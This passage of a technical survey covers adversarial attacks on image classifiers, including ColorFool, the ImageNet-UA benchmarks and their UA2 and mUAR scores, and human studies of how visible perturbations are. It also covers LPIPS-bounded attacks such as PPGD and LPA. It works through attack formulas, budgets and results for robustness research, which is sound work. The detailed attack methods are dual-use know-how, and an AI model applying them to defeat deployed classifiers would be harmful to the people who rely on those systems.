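*ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) also keeps lightness fixed but treats each part of the scene separately. A segmentation network first finds people, sky, water and plants, whose colours viewers know well. ColorFool leaves people unchanged, limits plants to greens and yellows, and limits sky and water to greens and blues. Other regions, such as walls and curtains, can take any colour. This black-box attack tries random colours and allows larger changes with each attempt.

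| Attack | What stays fixed | What can vary |
|---|---|---|
| ReColorAdv | equal colours stay equal | lightness and colour, within a budget |
| Hue and saturation shift | value of each pixel | one hue shift and one saturation shift for the whole image |
| cAdv | lightness of each pixel | colours from a colourisation network |
| ColorFool | lightness of each pixel, and people's colours | the colour of each region |

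Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, tested whether people notice such changes. They attacked an ImageNet network trained on L-infinity noise with the hue and saturation shift, cAdv and Natural Color Fool, a 2022 attack that recolours regions using realistic colours from a photograph dataset. Participants rated single images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real):

| Attack | Success rate | Mean rating, attacked | Mean rating, real |
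|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shift | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |

Fazlija and colleagues had defined an attack as imperceptible if the two ratings differed by at most 0.2 points, but the actual gaps were 2 to 2.7 points. Choosing realistic colours for each region did not make the pictures look real, although the attacks may have needed larger changes to fool the robust network than they would for an ordinary one. The study did not include ReColorAdv, whose budget rules out the most extreme of these changes.

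Recent work on attacks without a pixel limit has largely moved to diffusion models, according to *ScoreAdv* (2025).

### Which real changes the family resembles

Some ordinary changes to a photograph alter each pixel according only to its colour, so a single function can describe them. White balance roughly multiplies each of the red, green and blue values by its own constant. A camera's response curve converts equal amounts of light into equal pixel values. Making the lighting of a whole scene slightly dimmer or warmer has a similar effect.

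The budget allows only mild colour changes. In RGB, a limit of 0.1 allows a 10% increase in the red channel at every value, but a 20% increase exceeds the limit for any red value above about 128 out of 255. ReColorAdv can also change colours in ways that no camera would, so a network could do much better on photographs with the wrong white balance than its score under attack suggests. Laidlaw and Feizi did not test this.

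ReColorAdv cannot make colour changes that depend on position. For example, a tree's new shadow might darken half of a white wall and leave the other half white. No single function of colour can do this, because both halves started with the same colour. The same applies to a spotlight, a reflection on a car door, or a lens that darkens the corners of a picture. ReColorAdv can darken an existing shadow, because the shaded pixels already differ in colour from the lit ones, but it would also darken everything else of that colour, such as a grey coat in full sunlight.

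## ImageNet-UA, a suite of attacks held out from training

A network trained on StAdv or ReColorAdv has an advantage when a test uses the same attack. ImageNet-UA removes this advantage by testing networks on attacks that developers must keep out of training.

Two different benchmarks have this name. Kang, Sun and colleagues released the first in 2019, and Kaufmann and colleagues replaced it in 2023 in a new version of the same paper:

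| | 2019 edition | 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | ImageNet-100 | full ImageNet |
| Attacks in the overall score | L1, JPEG, Elastic, Fog, Gabor, Snow | JPEG, Elastic, Gabor, Snow, Wood, Glitch, Kaleidoscope, Pixel |
| Budgets per attack | six | three, with the medium one as standard |
| Score for one attack | UAR | robust accuracy |
| Overall score | mUAR | UA2 |

Four attacks appear in both editions, but with different budgets. The budget for Elastic ranges from 0.25 to 16 in the first edition and from 0.1 to 0.5 in the second.

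The overall scores are on different scales too. A ResNet-50 trained on L2 attacks had an mUAR of 50.7 in the 2019 edition, and another had a UA2 of 13.9 in the 2023 edition. The lower score doesn't mean that the second network was less robust, because mUAR compares a network with other defences, includes small budgets and uses the easier dataset.

### How the 2019 edition scores a network

A robust accuracy of 40% is a poor result if other networks reach 85% under the same attack, and a good one if none exceeds 42%. Kang and colleagues therefore compared each network with networks that had trained on the attack in question. They call the best accuracy that any of these networks achieved under attack $A$ at budget $\varepsilon$ the adversarial training accuracy, or ATA. The Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR) of a network $M$ is

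$$\text{UAR}(A, M) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k, M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}$$

where $\text{Acc}$ is the network's own accuracy under the attack. Here are the published ATA values for Elastic, which warps the image, with results for an invented network:

| Elastic budget | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATA | 85.9% | 83.2% | 78.1% | 75.6% | 57.0% | 22.5% | 402.3 |
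| Invented network | 80% | 70% | 45% | 20% | 5% | 0% | 220 |

The invented network's UAR is 100 × 220/402.3, or 54.7. Because the formula divides one sum by the other instead of averaging six ratios, the budgets at which every defence does poorly have little influence on the score. Matching the ATA adds only 5.6 points at the largest budget, compared with 21.4 at the smallest.

According to OpenAI, which announced the metric in August 2019, a score near 100 means that a network does about as well as a defence built with prior knowledge of the attack. It is hard to reach 100 with a single network, because the six ATA values can come from six different networks. But a better network could score above 100, since the ATA values come from ResNet-50s trained in 2019.

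The mUAR is the mean UAR over the six attacks. An ordinary ResNet-50 had UARs of 20.1 for L1 (which limits the sum of the absolute changes), 24.9 for Elastic, 1.8 for JPEG, 15.8 for Fog, 11.9 for Snow and 4.9 for Gabor, which gives an mUAR of 13.2.

### How the 2019 budgets were chosen

OpenAI warns that testing too narrow a range of distortion budgets can reverse the conclusion about which of two networks is more robust. It recommends finding the largest range at which people still recognise the images. Checking only images made against an undefended network is misleading, because a small distortion can fool such a network and the attack leaves most of its budget unused, but the same attack distorts images much more against a more robust network.

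Kang and colleagues therefore set the budgets using adversarially trained networks. They started with L-infinity budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 levels, over which ATA falls from 84.6% to 12.9%. For every other attack, they looked for six budgets with roughly the same ATA values.

The match is good for small budgets and poor for large ones. At the sixth budget, ATA is 64.7% for Fog but 1.1% for JPEG. Quadrupling the Fog budget from 2,048 to 8,192 lowers ATA by less than 4 points, so the attack becomes barely harder for a network trained on it. Dividing by ATA partly corrects for these differences.

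Anyone testing a new network can reuse the published ATA values, but adding a new attack takes a lot of compute because someone first has to train networks on it at many perturbation budgets.

### The shared recipe of the 2023 edition

The 2023 edition has nineteen attacks, and eighteen of them are new. All use the same recipe. An attack is a function $A$ that takes the original image $x$ and a set of latent variables $\delta$, the adjustable settings of the distortion, and produces an altered image:

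$$x' = A(x, \delta), \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

In a snow attack, for example, $\delta$ holds the brightness of the flakes. The norm is L-infinity or L2, depending on the attack. Because $A$ is differentiable, PGD can search for the most harmful settings. It runs on $\delta$ instead of the pixels, starts from random values and generates a new altered image in each round. On ImageNet, the eight attacks in the overall score run for 80 to 100 rounds, and the other eleven for 30 to 80. (Kaufmann and colleagues print the search as a minimisation of the loss, which would help the classifier and is presumably a slip.)

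The budget limits the attack's settings, $\delta$, rather than the pixel values, so a small change in $\delta$ can change some pixels greatly, as when a white flake appears on a black coat. It also allows some attacks to distort the image before the search begins, because part of their pattern is random and always present.

Kaufmann and colleagues preferred this method to image generators, whose output is often hard to bound, and to brute-force searches, which are slow. Most of their attacks take little longer than ordinary PGD. UA2 varied little across five random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.04 for an L2-trained one.

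### The eight core attacks

**Wood** overlays a pattern of rings like the grain in a cut log. The pattern comes from

$$F(x, y) = \sin\left(\sqrt{x^2+y^2}\right)$$

The square root is the distance from the centre, so all points at the same distance have the same brightness. The latent variables change the coordinates that go into the formula, which bends the rings.

**Glitch** imitates a corrupted image file. It greys out the picture, cuts it into horizontal bars, and shifts the red, green and blue channels sideways by separate amounts within each bar. The attack optimises these shifts, which produce coloured fringes.

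**JPEG** perturbs an image in its compressed form. A JPEG file describes each small patch of an image as a sum of wave patterns and stores a rounded strength for each wave. The attack changes these strengths within an L-infinity limit, then converts the result back to pixels. Rounding normally gives a gradient of zero, so the attack uses a differentiable approximation of it.

**Gabor** covers parts of the image with Gabor noise, which consists of small striped patches that fade at the edges. The program starts with a grid that is mostly zeros and draws a patch at each nonzero value. The attack optimises the values in this grid.

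**Kaleidoscope** places randomly coloured polygons over the picture, then adjusts the uniform colour inside each polygon and the brightness of each pixel along its border.

**Pixel** makes the image look low-resolution. It divides the image into square blocks and moves the pixels in each block towards the block's average colour. For example, four grey pixels with values of 100, 120, 140 and 160 average 130, so moving them halfway to the average gives 115, 125, 135 and 145. The attacker sets the level of pixelation separately for each block, and can therefore blur the details that most affect the network's prediction and leave others sharp.

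**Elastic**, adapted from StAdv, is the only core attack that isn't new. It smooths the flow field with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each vector with a weighted average of those around it, whereas StAdv penalises rough warps. Elastic also has a fixed L2 budget, which StAdv lacks.

**Snow** adds snowflakes. A filter spreads the few non-zero entries of a grid into flakes, and the attack optimises each flake's brightness.

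Kaufmann and colleagues chose these eight because they are varied and remain effective against both small and large networks.

### Budgets for the core attacks

Each attack has a low, a medium and a high budget on ImageNet. UA2 without any further label means the medium one.

| Attack | Low | Medium | High | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.1 | L-infinity |
| Glitch | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 | L-infinity |
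| JPEG | 1/255 | 3/255 | 6/255 | L-infinity |
| Gabor | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | L-infinity |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | L-infinity |
| Pixel | 3 | 5 | 10 | L2 |
| Elastic | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | L2 |
| Snow | 10 | 15 | 25 | L2 |

The units differ from row to row, even between attacks with the same norm. Wood and Glitch both have a medium budget of 0.05, but Wood's limits the coordinates of a ring pattern and Glitch's limits a sideways shift of colours. The JPEG budget of 3/255 applies to the strengths of wave patterns rather than to pixels, and changing one strength can alter every pixel in a patch. The relative severity of two attacks, such as Snow at 15 and Elastic at 0.25, therefore can't be judged by comparing their budgets.

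CIFAR-10-UA, a separate version for CIFAR-10, changes some of the budgets. For instance, the medium Snow budget is 4 instead of 15. Readers therefore need to know the attack, edition and dataset to interpret a budget.

### Whether people still recognise the images

Kaufmann and colleagues checked the medium budgets in a study with paid online participants, using images from 200 ImageNet classes. For each image, four participants picked a label from several options or marked the image as too corrupted, and the majority vote decided the answer.

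| Images | Correct | Corrupted or ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.4% | 4.2% |
| Gabor | 93.4% | 4.0% |
| JPEG | 93.4% | 0.6% |
| Kaleidoscope | 93.0% | 6.2% |
| Pixel | 92.6% | 1.8% |
| Elastic | 92.0% | 2.0% |
| Wood | 91.4% | 1.8% |
| Snow | 90.0% | 3.2% |
| Glitch | 80.2% | 16.0% |

The reported average human accuracy on the attacked images is 91.2%, though the eight figures in the table average 90.8%. Either way, the attacks lower accuracy by only 4 or 5 points on average. The exception is Glitch, where people failed on about a fifth of the images, so a network can't be expected to do much better than 80% on it.

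The test was easier for people than for the networks because participants chose from a short list that they knew contained the correct answer, while a network chooses from 1,000 classes. The study also doesn't report which network the images were made to fool. If that network was undefended, the attacks may have used little of their budgets, and images made against a robust network could be harder to recognise.

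### The eleven extra attacks

The other attacks are available for tuning a defence, or for testing it more fully, but don't count towards UA2:

| Attack | What it does |
|---|---|
| Blur | blends each pixel with a blurred copy of the image |
| Edge | adds L-infinity noise only along the outlines of objects |
| FBM | overlays several layers of cloud-like noise |
| Fog | adds fog from a method used in computer graphics |
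| HSV | changes hue, saturation and value |
| Klotski | cuts the image into blocks and slides them |
| Mix | blends in an image from another class |
| Polkadot | adds coloured circles and adjusts their sizes |
| Prison | places grey bars over the image and alters only the bars |
| Texture | whitens surfaces and blackens outlines |
| Whirlpool | twists parts of the image in spirals |

The HSV attack converts the image to hue, saturation and value, runs PGD on those channels, and smooths the changes with a Gaussian filter. It can therefore change two pixels of the same colour differently if they are far apart, which ReColorAdv can't do. Its medium budget is 0.03 in L-infinity.

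Mix is the attack most likely to change the correct label, because it adds the content of a second image. Its high budget on ImageNet is four times its medium budget. The human study covered only the eight core attacks, so there is no comparable evidence that people can still label images altered by Mix.

### What a defender may not do

Under the 2023 edition's rules, a defence must let the attacker compute gradients, which excludes designs that only mask them, and the defender must not use any of the eight core attacks to build it. Training on L-infinity or L2 noise is allowed because neither is a core attack.

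A developer could follow the second rule and still prepare for part of the test, because some permitted attacks resemble the forbidden ones. Elastic is adapted from StAdv, so a network trained on StAdv has already learned to handle similar warps. Whirlpool, which is available for tuning, also moves pixels. Published UA2 scores are therefore easier to interpret when the developer lists every attack used in training and tuning.

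### UA2 and the baseline scores

UA2 is the plain average of a network's robust accuracies under the eight core attacks:

$$\text{UA2} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{A} \text{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_A, f)$$

The next table lists results for ten networks at the medium budgets. The L-infinity column gives accuracy under PGD at 4/255.

| Network | Adversarial training | Clean | L-infinity | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
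| DINOv2 ViT-large | none | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |
| ViT-base | L-infinity, 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| ConvNeXt-base | L-infinity, 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | none | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-huge | none | 86.3% | 0.0% | 17.7% |
| Swin-base | none | 85.3% | 0.0% | 15.2% |
| ResNet-50 | L2, 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ResNet-50 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
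| ResNet-50 with CutMix | none | 78.6% | 0.5% | 6.1% |
| ResNet-50 | none | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |

The top network, DINOv2, learned from a very large collection of images without labels. Its robust accuracies were 14.3% for JPEG, 42.6% for Elastic, 39.7% for Wood, 17.7% for Glitch, 46.2% for Kaleidoscope, 17.2% for Pixel, 14.2% for Snow and 29.9% for Gabor. These add up to 221.8, and dividing by 8 gives 27.7. (A summary table in the same paper gives 27.2, which doesn't match the individual results.)

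Several networks without adversarial training have a high UA2 and an L-infinity accuracy of zero. Newer designs and training methods seem to help even when nobody has trained the network on attacks. ConvNeXt-V2 differs from ConvNeXt-V1 mainly in its self-supervised pretraining and a new normalisation layer:

| Parameters | ConvNeXt-V1 | ConvNeXt-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| about 28 million | 5.1% | 9.8% |
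| 89 million | 9.7% | 14.9% |
| 198 million | 10.6% | 19.1% |

UA2 rises with size in both columns, and the newer version scores higher at every size. However, Kaufmann and colleagues report diminishing returns from size alone, and even the best score is far below human accuracy.

Kaufmann and colleagues also evaluated defences designed for several or unknown attacks, some of which did better than L-infinity or L2 training.

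### Where the L2 lead comes from

Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as a stronger baseline than L-infinity training, because their best L2-trained ResNet-50 had a UA2 of 13.9% and their best L-infinity-trained one had 10.0%. The individual attacks tell a different story:

| Attack | L2-trained | L-infinity-trained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 39.7% | 6.9% | +32.8 |
| Pixel | 9.7% | 5.2% | +4.5 |
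| Gabor | 2.5% | 1.2% | +1.3 |
| Elastic | 11.9% | 11.8% | +0.1 |
| Snow | 15.4% | 15.6% | −0.2 |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.3% | 0.7% | −0.4 |
| Glitch | 12.2% | 14.4% | −2.2 |
| Wood | 19.4% | 23.9% | −4.5 |

JPEG accounts for the whole lead. Without it, the average is 10.2% for L2 training and 10.4% for L-infinity training.

One possible reason is that JPEG perturbations resemble L2 ones more than L-infinity ones. The transform that turns pixels into wave patterns roughly preserves the L2 norm of a change, but not its largest value. Small changes to many waves can add up at one pixel and exceed an L-infinity limit. The 33-point gap still seems unusually large, since the L-infinity-trained ConvNeXt-base and ViT-base scored 39.0% and 52.6% under JPEG.

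The lead also depends on how much clean accuracy the model loses in training. With smaller training budgets, an L2-trained ResNet-50 and an L-infinity-trained one both had a clean accuracy of 69.1% and a UA2 of 6.4%.

On CIFAR-10, UA2 scores vary with the training budget and the training data. Kaufmann and colleagues measured 45.8% for L2 training at a budget of 1.0 and 41.5% for L-infinity training at 8/255. With half those budgets and a training set of 50 million generated images, the scores were 51.2% for L2 and 51.5% for L-infinity.

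A later study found a small lead for L-infinity training. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, tested two CIFAR-10 networks on all eight core attacks at the medium budgets. One had trained on L2 attacks at 0.5 and the other on L-infinity attacks at 8/255:

| Attack | L2-trained | L-infinity-trained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
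| JPEG | 64.2% | 54.0% | +10.2 |
| Wood | 70.9% | 64.2% | +6.6 |
| Glitch | 80.3% | 75.9% | +4.4 |
| Gabor | 66.9% | 68.9% | −2.0 |
| Pixel | 15.0% | 20.6% | −5.6 |
| Elastic | 45.1% | 51.0% | −5.9 |
| Kaleidoscope | 30.1% | 39.4% | −9.4 |
| Snow | 24.6% | 36.8% | −12.2 |
| Mean | 49.6% | 51.4% | −1.7 |

L2 training again helped most against JPEG, but its losses on the other attacks outweighed that gain. The L2-trained network had higher clean accuracy (91.1% compared with 85.5%), so neither network was better on both clean accuracy and robustness. The evidence for preferring L2 training is therefore weak outside the original ImageNet comparison.

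### How much the search contributes

To find out how harmful the distortions are without any search, Kaufmann and colleagues also applied them with random settings. The table compares this with the optimised attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50, which had a clean accuracy of 75.2% in this test:

| Attack | Random settings | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 74.8% | 3.1% |
| JPEG | 74.3% | 0.0% |
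| Pixel | 74.1% | 4.8% |
| Elastic | 62.8% | 22.2% |
| Glitch | 55.8% | 10.0% |
| Wood | 55.7% | 30.8% |
| Gabor | 47.7% | 30.4% |
| Kaleidoscope | 6.3% | 4.3% |
| Mean | 56.4% | 13.2% |

The test was evidently milder than the main benchmark, where the same kind of network had a UA2 of 1.6%, so only the comparison between the two columns is informative.

Random snow, JPEG changes and pixelation barely reduce accuracy, but the search makes them reduce it drastically. Kaleidoscope's random polygons already reduce accuracy to 6.3%, so the search can lower it only a little further. Kaleidoscope therefore mainly measures whether this network can recognise an object behind coloured shapes.

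DINOv2 also ranks first because of its score on Kaleidoscope, which is 46.2%, compared with 8.1% for the adversarially trained ViT-base, which is second overall. Without Kaleidoscope, DINOv2 would average 25.1% and the ViT-base 28.3%. Random polygons may be a reasonable test of unforeseen damage, but DINOv2's lead comes more from this one attack than from general resistance to a search.

A plain average makes this kind of result likely, because the attacks whose scores vary most have the most influence on the ranking. Among the ten networks above, accuracy ranges from 0.0% to 52.6% on JPEG but from 0.3% to 17.2% on Pixel. Replacing the worst JPEG score with the best would raise UA2 by 6.6 points, compared with 2.1 points for Pixel. The 2019 edition reduced such differences by dividing by ATA.

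Random search is much less effective than gradient search on most of these attacks. In another test, trying up to 1,000 random settings per image left average accuracy at 74.1%, while gradient search reduced it to 7.2%.

Adversarial images made on one network also transfer poorly to another. When Kaufmann and colleagues made them on the ResNet-50 and tested them on a small ViT, the ViT's average accuracy was 60.0%. It scored 69.2% when the attacks used random settings and 6.5% when they targeted it directly. A UA2 score therefore measures accuracy against an attacker with full access to the network, and an attacker without that access would lower accuracy much less.

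### DINOv2 under a stronger attack

An L-infinity accuracy of 15.3% is surprising for a network that never trained on attacked images. Kaufmann and colleagues checked this result using two attacks from AutoAttack, APGD-CE and its targeted version:

| Network | L-infinity budget | PGD | APGD-CE | Both APGD attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, L-infinity-trained | 2/255 | 46.8% | 46.2% | 43.6% |
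| ResNet-50, L-infinity-trained | 4/255 | 38.9% | 37.9% | 33.8% |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity-trained | 8/255 | 23.9% | 22.6% | 18.4% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 2/255 | 16.7% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 4/255 | 15.3% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 8/255 | 14.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The stronger attacks lower the ResNet-50's accuracy by 3 to 6 points and reduce DINOv2's to zero. DINOv2 had seemed robust to L-infinity perturbations because the weaker attack did not search well enough.

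In the PGD column, quadrupling the budget lowered DINOv2's accuracy by only 2.3 points, which is one of the symptoms of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues list.

The core attacks also use PGD, so the same weakness may inflate DINOv2's UA2. Its 14.3% under JPEG is particularly doubtful, because JPEG is the core attack most like ordinary pixel noise and the score is close to the L-infinity result that collapsed. If the JPEG score alone fell to zero, DINOv2's UA2 would be 25.9%, almost the same as the ViT-base's 25.8%. A small drop on any other attack would then put the ViT-base first.

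Kaufmann and colleagues didn't repeat the eight core attacks with the stronger search, but they suggest that future work use AutoAttack for comparison instead of plain PGD. The recipe should make this fairly simple, since APGD could search the latent variables the same way it searches pixels. Plain PGD already reduces the L-infinity accuracy of the ConvNeXt-V2 and Swin networks to zero, so there is no similar warning sign for them, but a better search could lower their UA2 as well.

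### An attacker who can choose

UA2 weights the eight attacks equally, as if each were equally likely. A real attacker who can try all of them would use whichever one works on a given image. Union accuracy, the share of images a network classifies correctly under every attack, measures accuracy against such an attacker. It can't exceed the network's lowest score on a single attack. That score is 14.2% for DINOv2, under Snow. It is 8.1% for the ViT-base and 0.3% for the L2-trained ResNet-50, both under Kaleidoscope.

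Dai and colleagues measured union accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the eight core attacks together with L2, L-infinity, StAdv and ReColorAdv. The L2-trained network had an average accuracy of 44.25% over the twelve attacks and a union accuracy of 0.10%. The L-infinity-trained network had 48.66% and 1.31%. StAdv alone reduced the two networks' accuracy to 0.79% and 6.34%, so it explains much of the gap between average and union accuracy, especially for the L2-trained network.

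## Whether budgets are comparable across families

The usual CIFAR-10 budgets are 8/255 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2, 0.05 for StAdv and 0.06 for ReColorAdv. They limit, respectively, the change in any one value, the length of the whole perturbation, the distance a pixel moves and the shift in a colour. If a network scores lower under StAdv than under ReColorAdv, it may be worse at handling warps, or the StAdv budget may allow a stronger attack.

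The choice of budget can reverse which perturbation family seems harder to resist. Laidlaw and colleagues attacked ImageNet-100 networks, each with the family it had been trained on. Accuracy was about 65% under StAdv at a budget of 0.05 and about 69% under ReColorAdv at 0.06, so colour changes seemed slightly easier to resist. With both budgets doubled, accuracy was about 45% under StAdv and 29% under ReColorAdv, so colour changes seemed much harder to resist.

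### Three criteria for matching budgets

Budgets for two families could be equivalent in at least three senses:

- People can't see the change. The budget for each family goes up to the point where viewers start to notice a difference.
- People keep the label. The change may be obvious, like a sticker on a photograph of a dog, as long as the picture still shows a dog.
- Models find the attacks equally hard. Each budget reduces the accuracy of some reference network by the same amount.

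Setting budgets by how hard the attacks are to resist gives different values from setting them by how visible the changes are. In tests by Laidlaw and colleagues, an L2 attack at 4.71 and a StAdv attack at 0.1 were about equally hard to resist, succeeding 59% and 55% of the time against networks trained to resist them. But viewers noticed the L2 changes in 12% of image pairs and the StAdv changes in 37%.

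Matching by difficulty sets the budgets so that two families are equally hard, so the results can't then be used to determine which is harder. The match also depends on the reference networks, so it can become outdated when training methods improve.

### A study of what people notice

The viewing test described for ReColorAdv was part of a larger study by Laidlaw and colleagues. Paid online participants saw a photograph and its attacked version for one second each, in random order, and said whether they were the same or different. Each attack targeted a network trained to resist it.

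The study covered seven attacks at three budgets each. Laidlaw and colleagues report about 1,000 answers per budget and 14,000 in total, on 2,800 image pairs. These numbers don't quite add up, since 1,000 answers at each of 21 budgets would make 21,000. The average was probably nearer 670 per budget. The false-alarm rate of 4.1% on identical pairs is a baseline for the other figures.

The table shows the five attacks that don't use LPIPS. Each percentage is the share of pairs that participants called different, and the L2 budgets are on the 0-to-1 scale.

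| Attack | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 2/255: 7% | 4/255: 11% | 8/255: 39% |
| L2 | 2.35: 8% | 4.71: 12% | 9.41: 51% |
| JPEG | 0.0625: 6% | 0.125: 16% | 0.25: 51% |
| StAdv | 0.025: 8% | 0.05: 17% | 0.1: 37% |
| ReColorAdv | 0.03: 14% | 0.06: 42% | 0.12: 75% |

Laidlaw and colleagues say that budgets with the same name are similarly visible. That is roughly true of the first four attacks, but ReColorAdv is far more visible at every budget. Its small budget is about as visible as the medium budgets of the others.

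The usual ReColorAdv budget of 0.06 also seems generous when measured with CIEDE2000, a formula for colour differences. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020), a difference below 1 is generally invisible, and one between 2 and 10 is visible at a glance. Making a mid-grey lighter by 6 units, which the budget allows, gives a difference of about 6.

### The strongest attack at equal visibility

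Using the small budget for ReColorAdv and the medium budgets for the rest gives a fairer comparison:

| Attack | Budget | Pairs called different | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 4.71 | 12% | 59.0% |
| L-infinity | 4/255 | 11% | 44.3% |
| StAdv | 0.05 | 17% | 34.7% |
| JPEG | 0.125 | 16% | 25.2% |
| ReColorAdv | 0.03 | 14% | 14.8% |

L2 is clearly the strongest of the five, although its changes are among the least visible. At the usual budgets, ReColorAdv and StAdv had similar success rates (30.8% and 34.7%), but when their changes were similarly visible, StAdv succeeded more than twice as often.

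Part of L2's lead over StAdv, JPEG and ReColorAdv may come from the search method, since Laidlaw and colleagues used AutoAttack only for L2 and L-infinity. That difference doesn't explain L2's 15-point lead over L-infinity. The success rates also depend on how well each network learned to resist the attack it was trained against, not only on the attack's strength.

### How LPIPS works

A study with human viewers is too slow to run inside an attack, which may need to check thousands of images. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, estimates how different two images look by comparing what happens inside a neural network. Laidlaw and colleagues compute it as follows:

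1. Run both images through the same fixed network and record the activations of several layers. Each layer has a grid of positions, with a list of numbers at each position.
2. Scale the list at each position to length 1, so that only the relative sizes of its numbers matter.
3. Divide every number in a layer by $\sqrt{w_l h_l}$, where $w_l$ and $h_l$ are the width and height of the layer's grid. This stops large layers from dominating.
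4. Join the results for all layers into one long vector, $\phi(x)$.
5. Take the straight-line distance between the two vectors:

$$d(x_1, x_2) = \|\phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2)\|_2$$

Take an invented network with one layer, two positions and two numbers at each position:

| Position | Original | Altered | Original, scaled | Altered, scaled | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | (4, 3) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.08 |
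| B | (3, 4) | (6, 8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 |

The activations at B have doubled, but their proportions are the same, so B adds nothing to the sum. Dividing the sum of 0.08 by two positions gives 0.04, and the square root of that is a distance of 0.2.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared each attack's mean LPIPS distance with the share of image pairs that viewers called different. The correlation was 0.94 with AlexNet and slightly lower with a ResNet-50. Even with an untrained network, LPIPS matched the viewers' answers better than L2 distance did.

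LPIPS values are comparable only if they come from the same network and the same version of the formula. Laidlaw and colleagues leave out the learned weights that the original version applies to the activations. On CIFAR-10, their attacked images had an average distance of 1.13 with AlexNet and 0.88 with an adversarially trained ResNet-50. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) reports LPIPS distances below 0.01 for attacks on the same dataset.

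### Attacks with an LPIPS budget

LPIPS can also be used to limit an attack. The perturbation set then contains every image within an LPIPS distance ε of the original, whether the attacker reaches it by noise, warping, recolouring or a mixture. Laidlaw and colleagues built two attacks that search this set.

Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent (PPGD) follows the same loop as PGD but measures its steps in LPIPS. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss, and let $J$ be the matrix that describes how each number in $\phi(x)$ responds to a small change in each pixel value. The best small step of LPIPS length $\eta$ is

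$$\delta = \eta\,\frac{(J^\top J)^{-1} g}{\|(J^{+})^\top g\|_2}$$

where $J^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $J$. The step favours pixel changes that raise the loss a lot and alter the LPIPS features little. If the features were just the pixel values, $J$ would be the identity matrix, and the formula would reduce to the L2 step, $\eta g/\|g\|_2$. Inverting such a large matrix takes too long, so PPGD approximates the step with five rounds of a standard method for solving linear equations. It also approximates the projection back into the set.

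The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) charges a penalty for exceeding the budget. It maximises

$$L(x') - \lambda \max\left(0,\ d(x', x) - \varepsilon\right)$$

where $L$ is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. The penalty is zero inside the budget and grows with the distance outside it. LPA starts with $\lambda$ at 0.01 and runs five rounds of optimisation, multiplying $\lambda$ by ten whenever the image ends up outside the budget. If the final image is still outside, LPA projects it back.

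Either attack can measure LPIPS with the network under attack or with a separate one. Laidlaw and colleagues use AlexNet for testing so that the budget means the same thing for every classifier. The table shows success rates against networks that had trained on LPIPS-bounded attacks:

| LPIPS budget | PPGD: called different | PPGD: success | LPA: called different | LPA: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
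| 0.25 | 7% | 47.9% | 14% | 76.5% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 68.6% | 27% | 98.4% |
| 1.0 | 25% | 91.8% | 45% | 100.0% |

LPA with a budget of 0.25 is about as visible as an L2 attack with a budget of 4.71, but it succeeds more often (76.5% compared with 59.0%). A classifier can therefore do well on all five narrower families and still fail on changes that people rarely notice.

### Objections to LPIPS

The correlation of 0.94 between LPIPS distance and visibility uses averages for each attack and budget, but a budget has to work for individual images. Averaging hides any images for which LPIPS is badly wrong. Including three budgets per attack also makes a high correlation easier to get, because a larger budget raises both LPIPS distance and visibility. L2 distance had the same advantage but correlated less well with visibility, so LPIPS captures something that L2 misses. The study collected only about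 five answers per image pair, which is too few to check LPIPS on individual images.

At an LPIPS budget of 0.5, viewers noticed LPA's changes three times as often as PPGD's, so the same limit allowed quite different levels of visibility. LPA may be better at finding changes that LPIPS underestimates, and PPGD may leave more of its budget unused.

LPIPS can also overestimate how different two images look. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports a mean LPIPS of 0.067 for L-infinity attacks at 8/255, and 0.074 for cropping an image by two pixels and resizing it. Resaving the image as a high-quality JPEG gave 0.006. If LPIPS scores a tiny crop about the same as strong noise, an LPIPS budget will restrict small shifts more than it should, given how people see them.

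Since LPIPS relies on a neural network, an attacker can target the measure itself. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) attacked DreamSim, a newer measure that combines three large networks. They altered photographs without visibly changing them, yet DreamSim scored the original and altered versions as far apart as pictures of different things.

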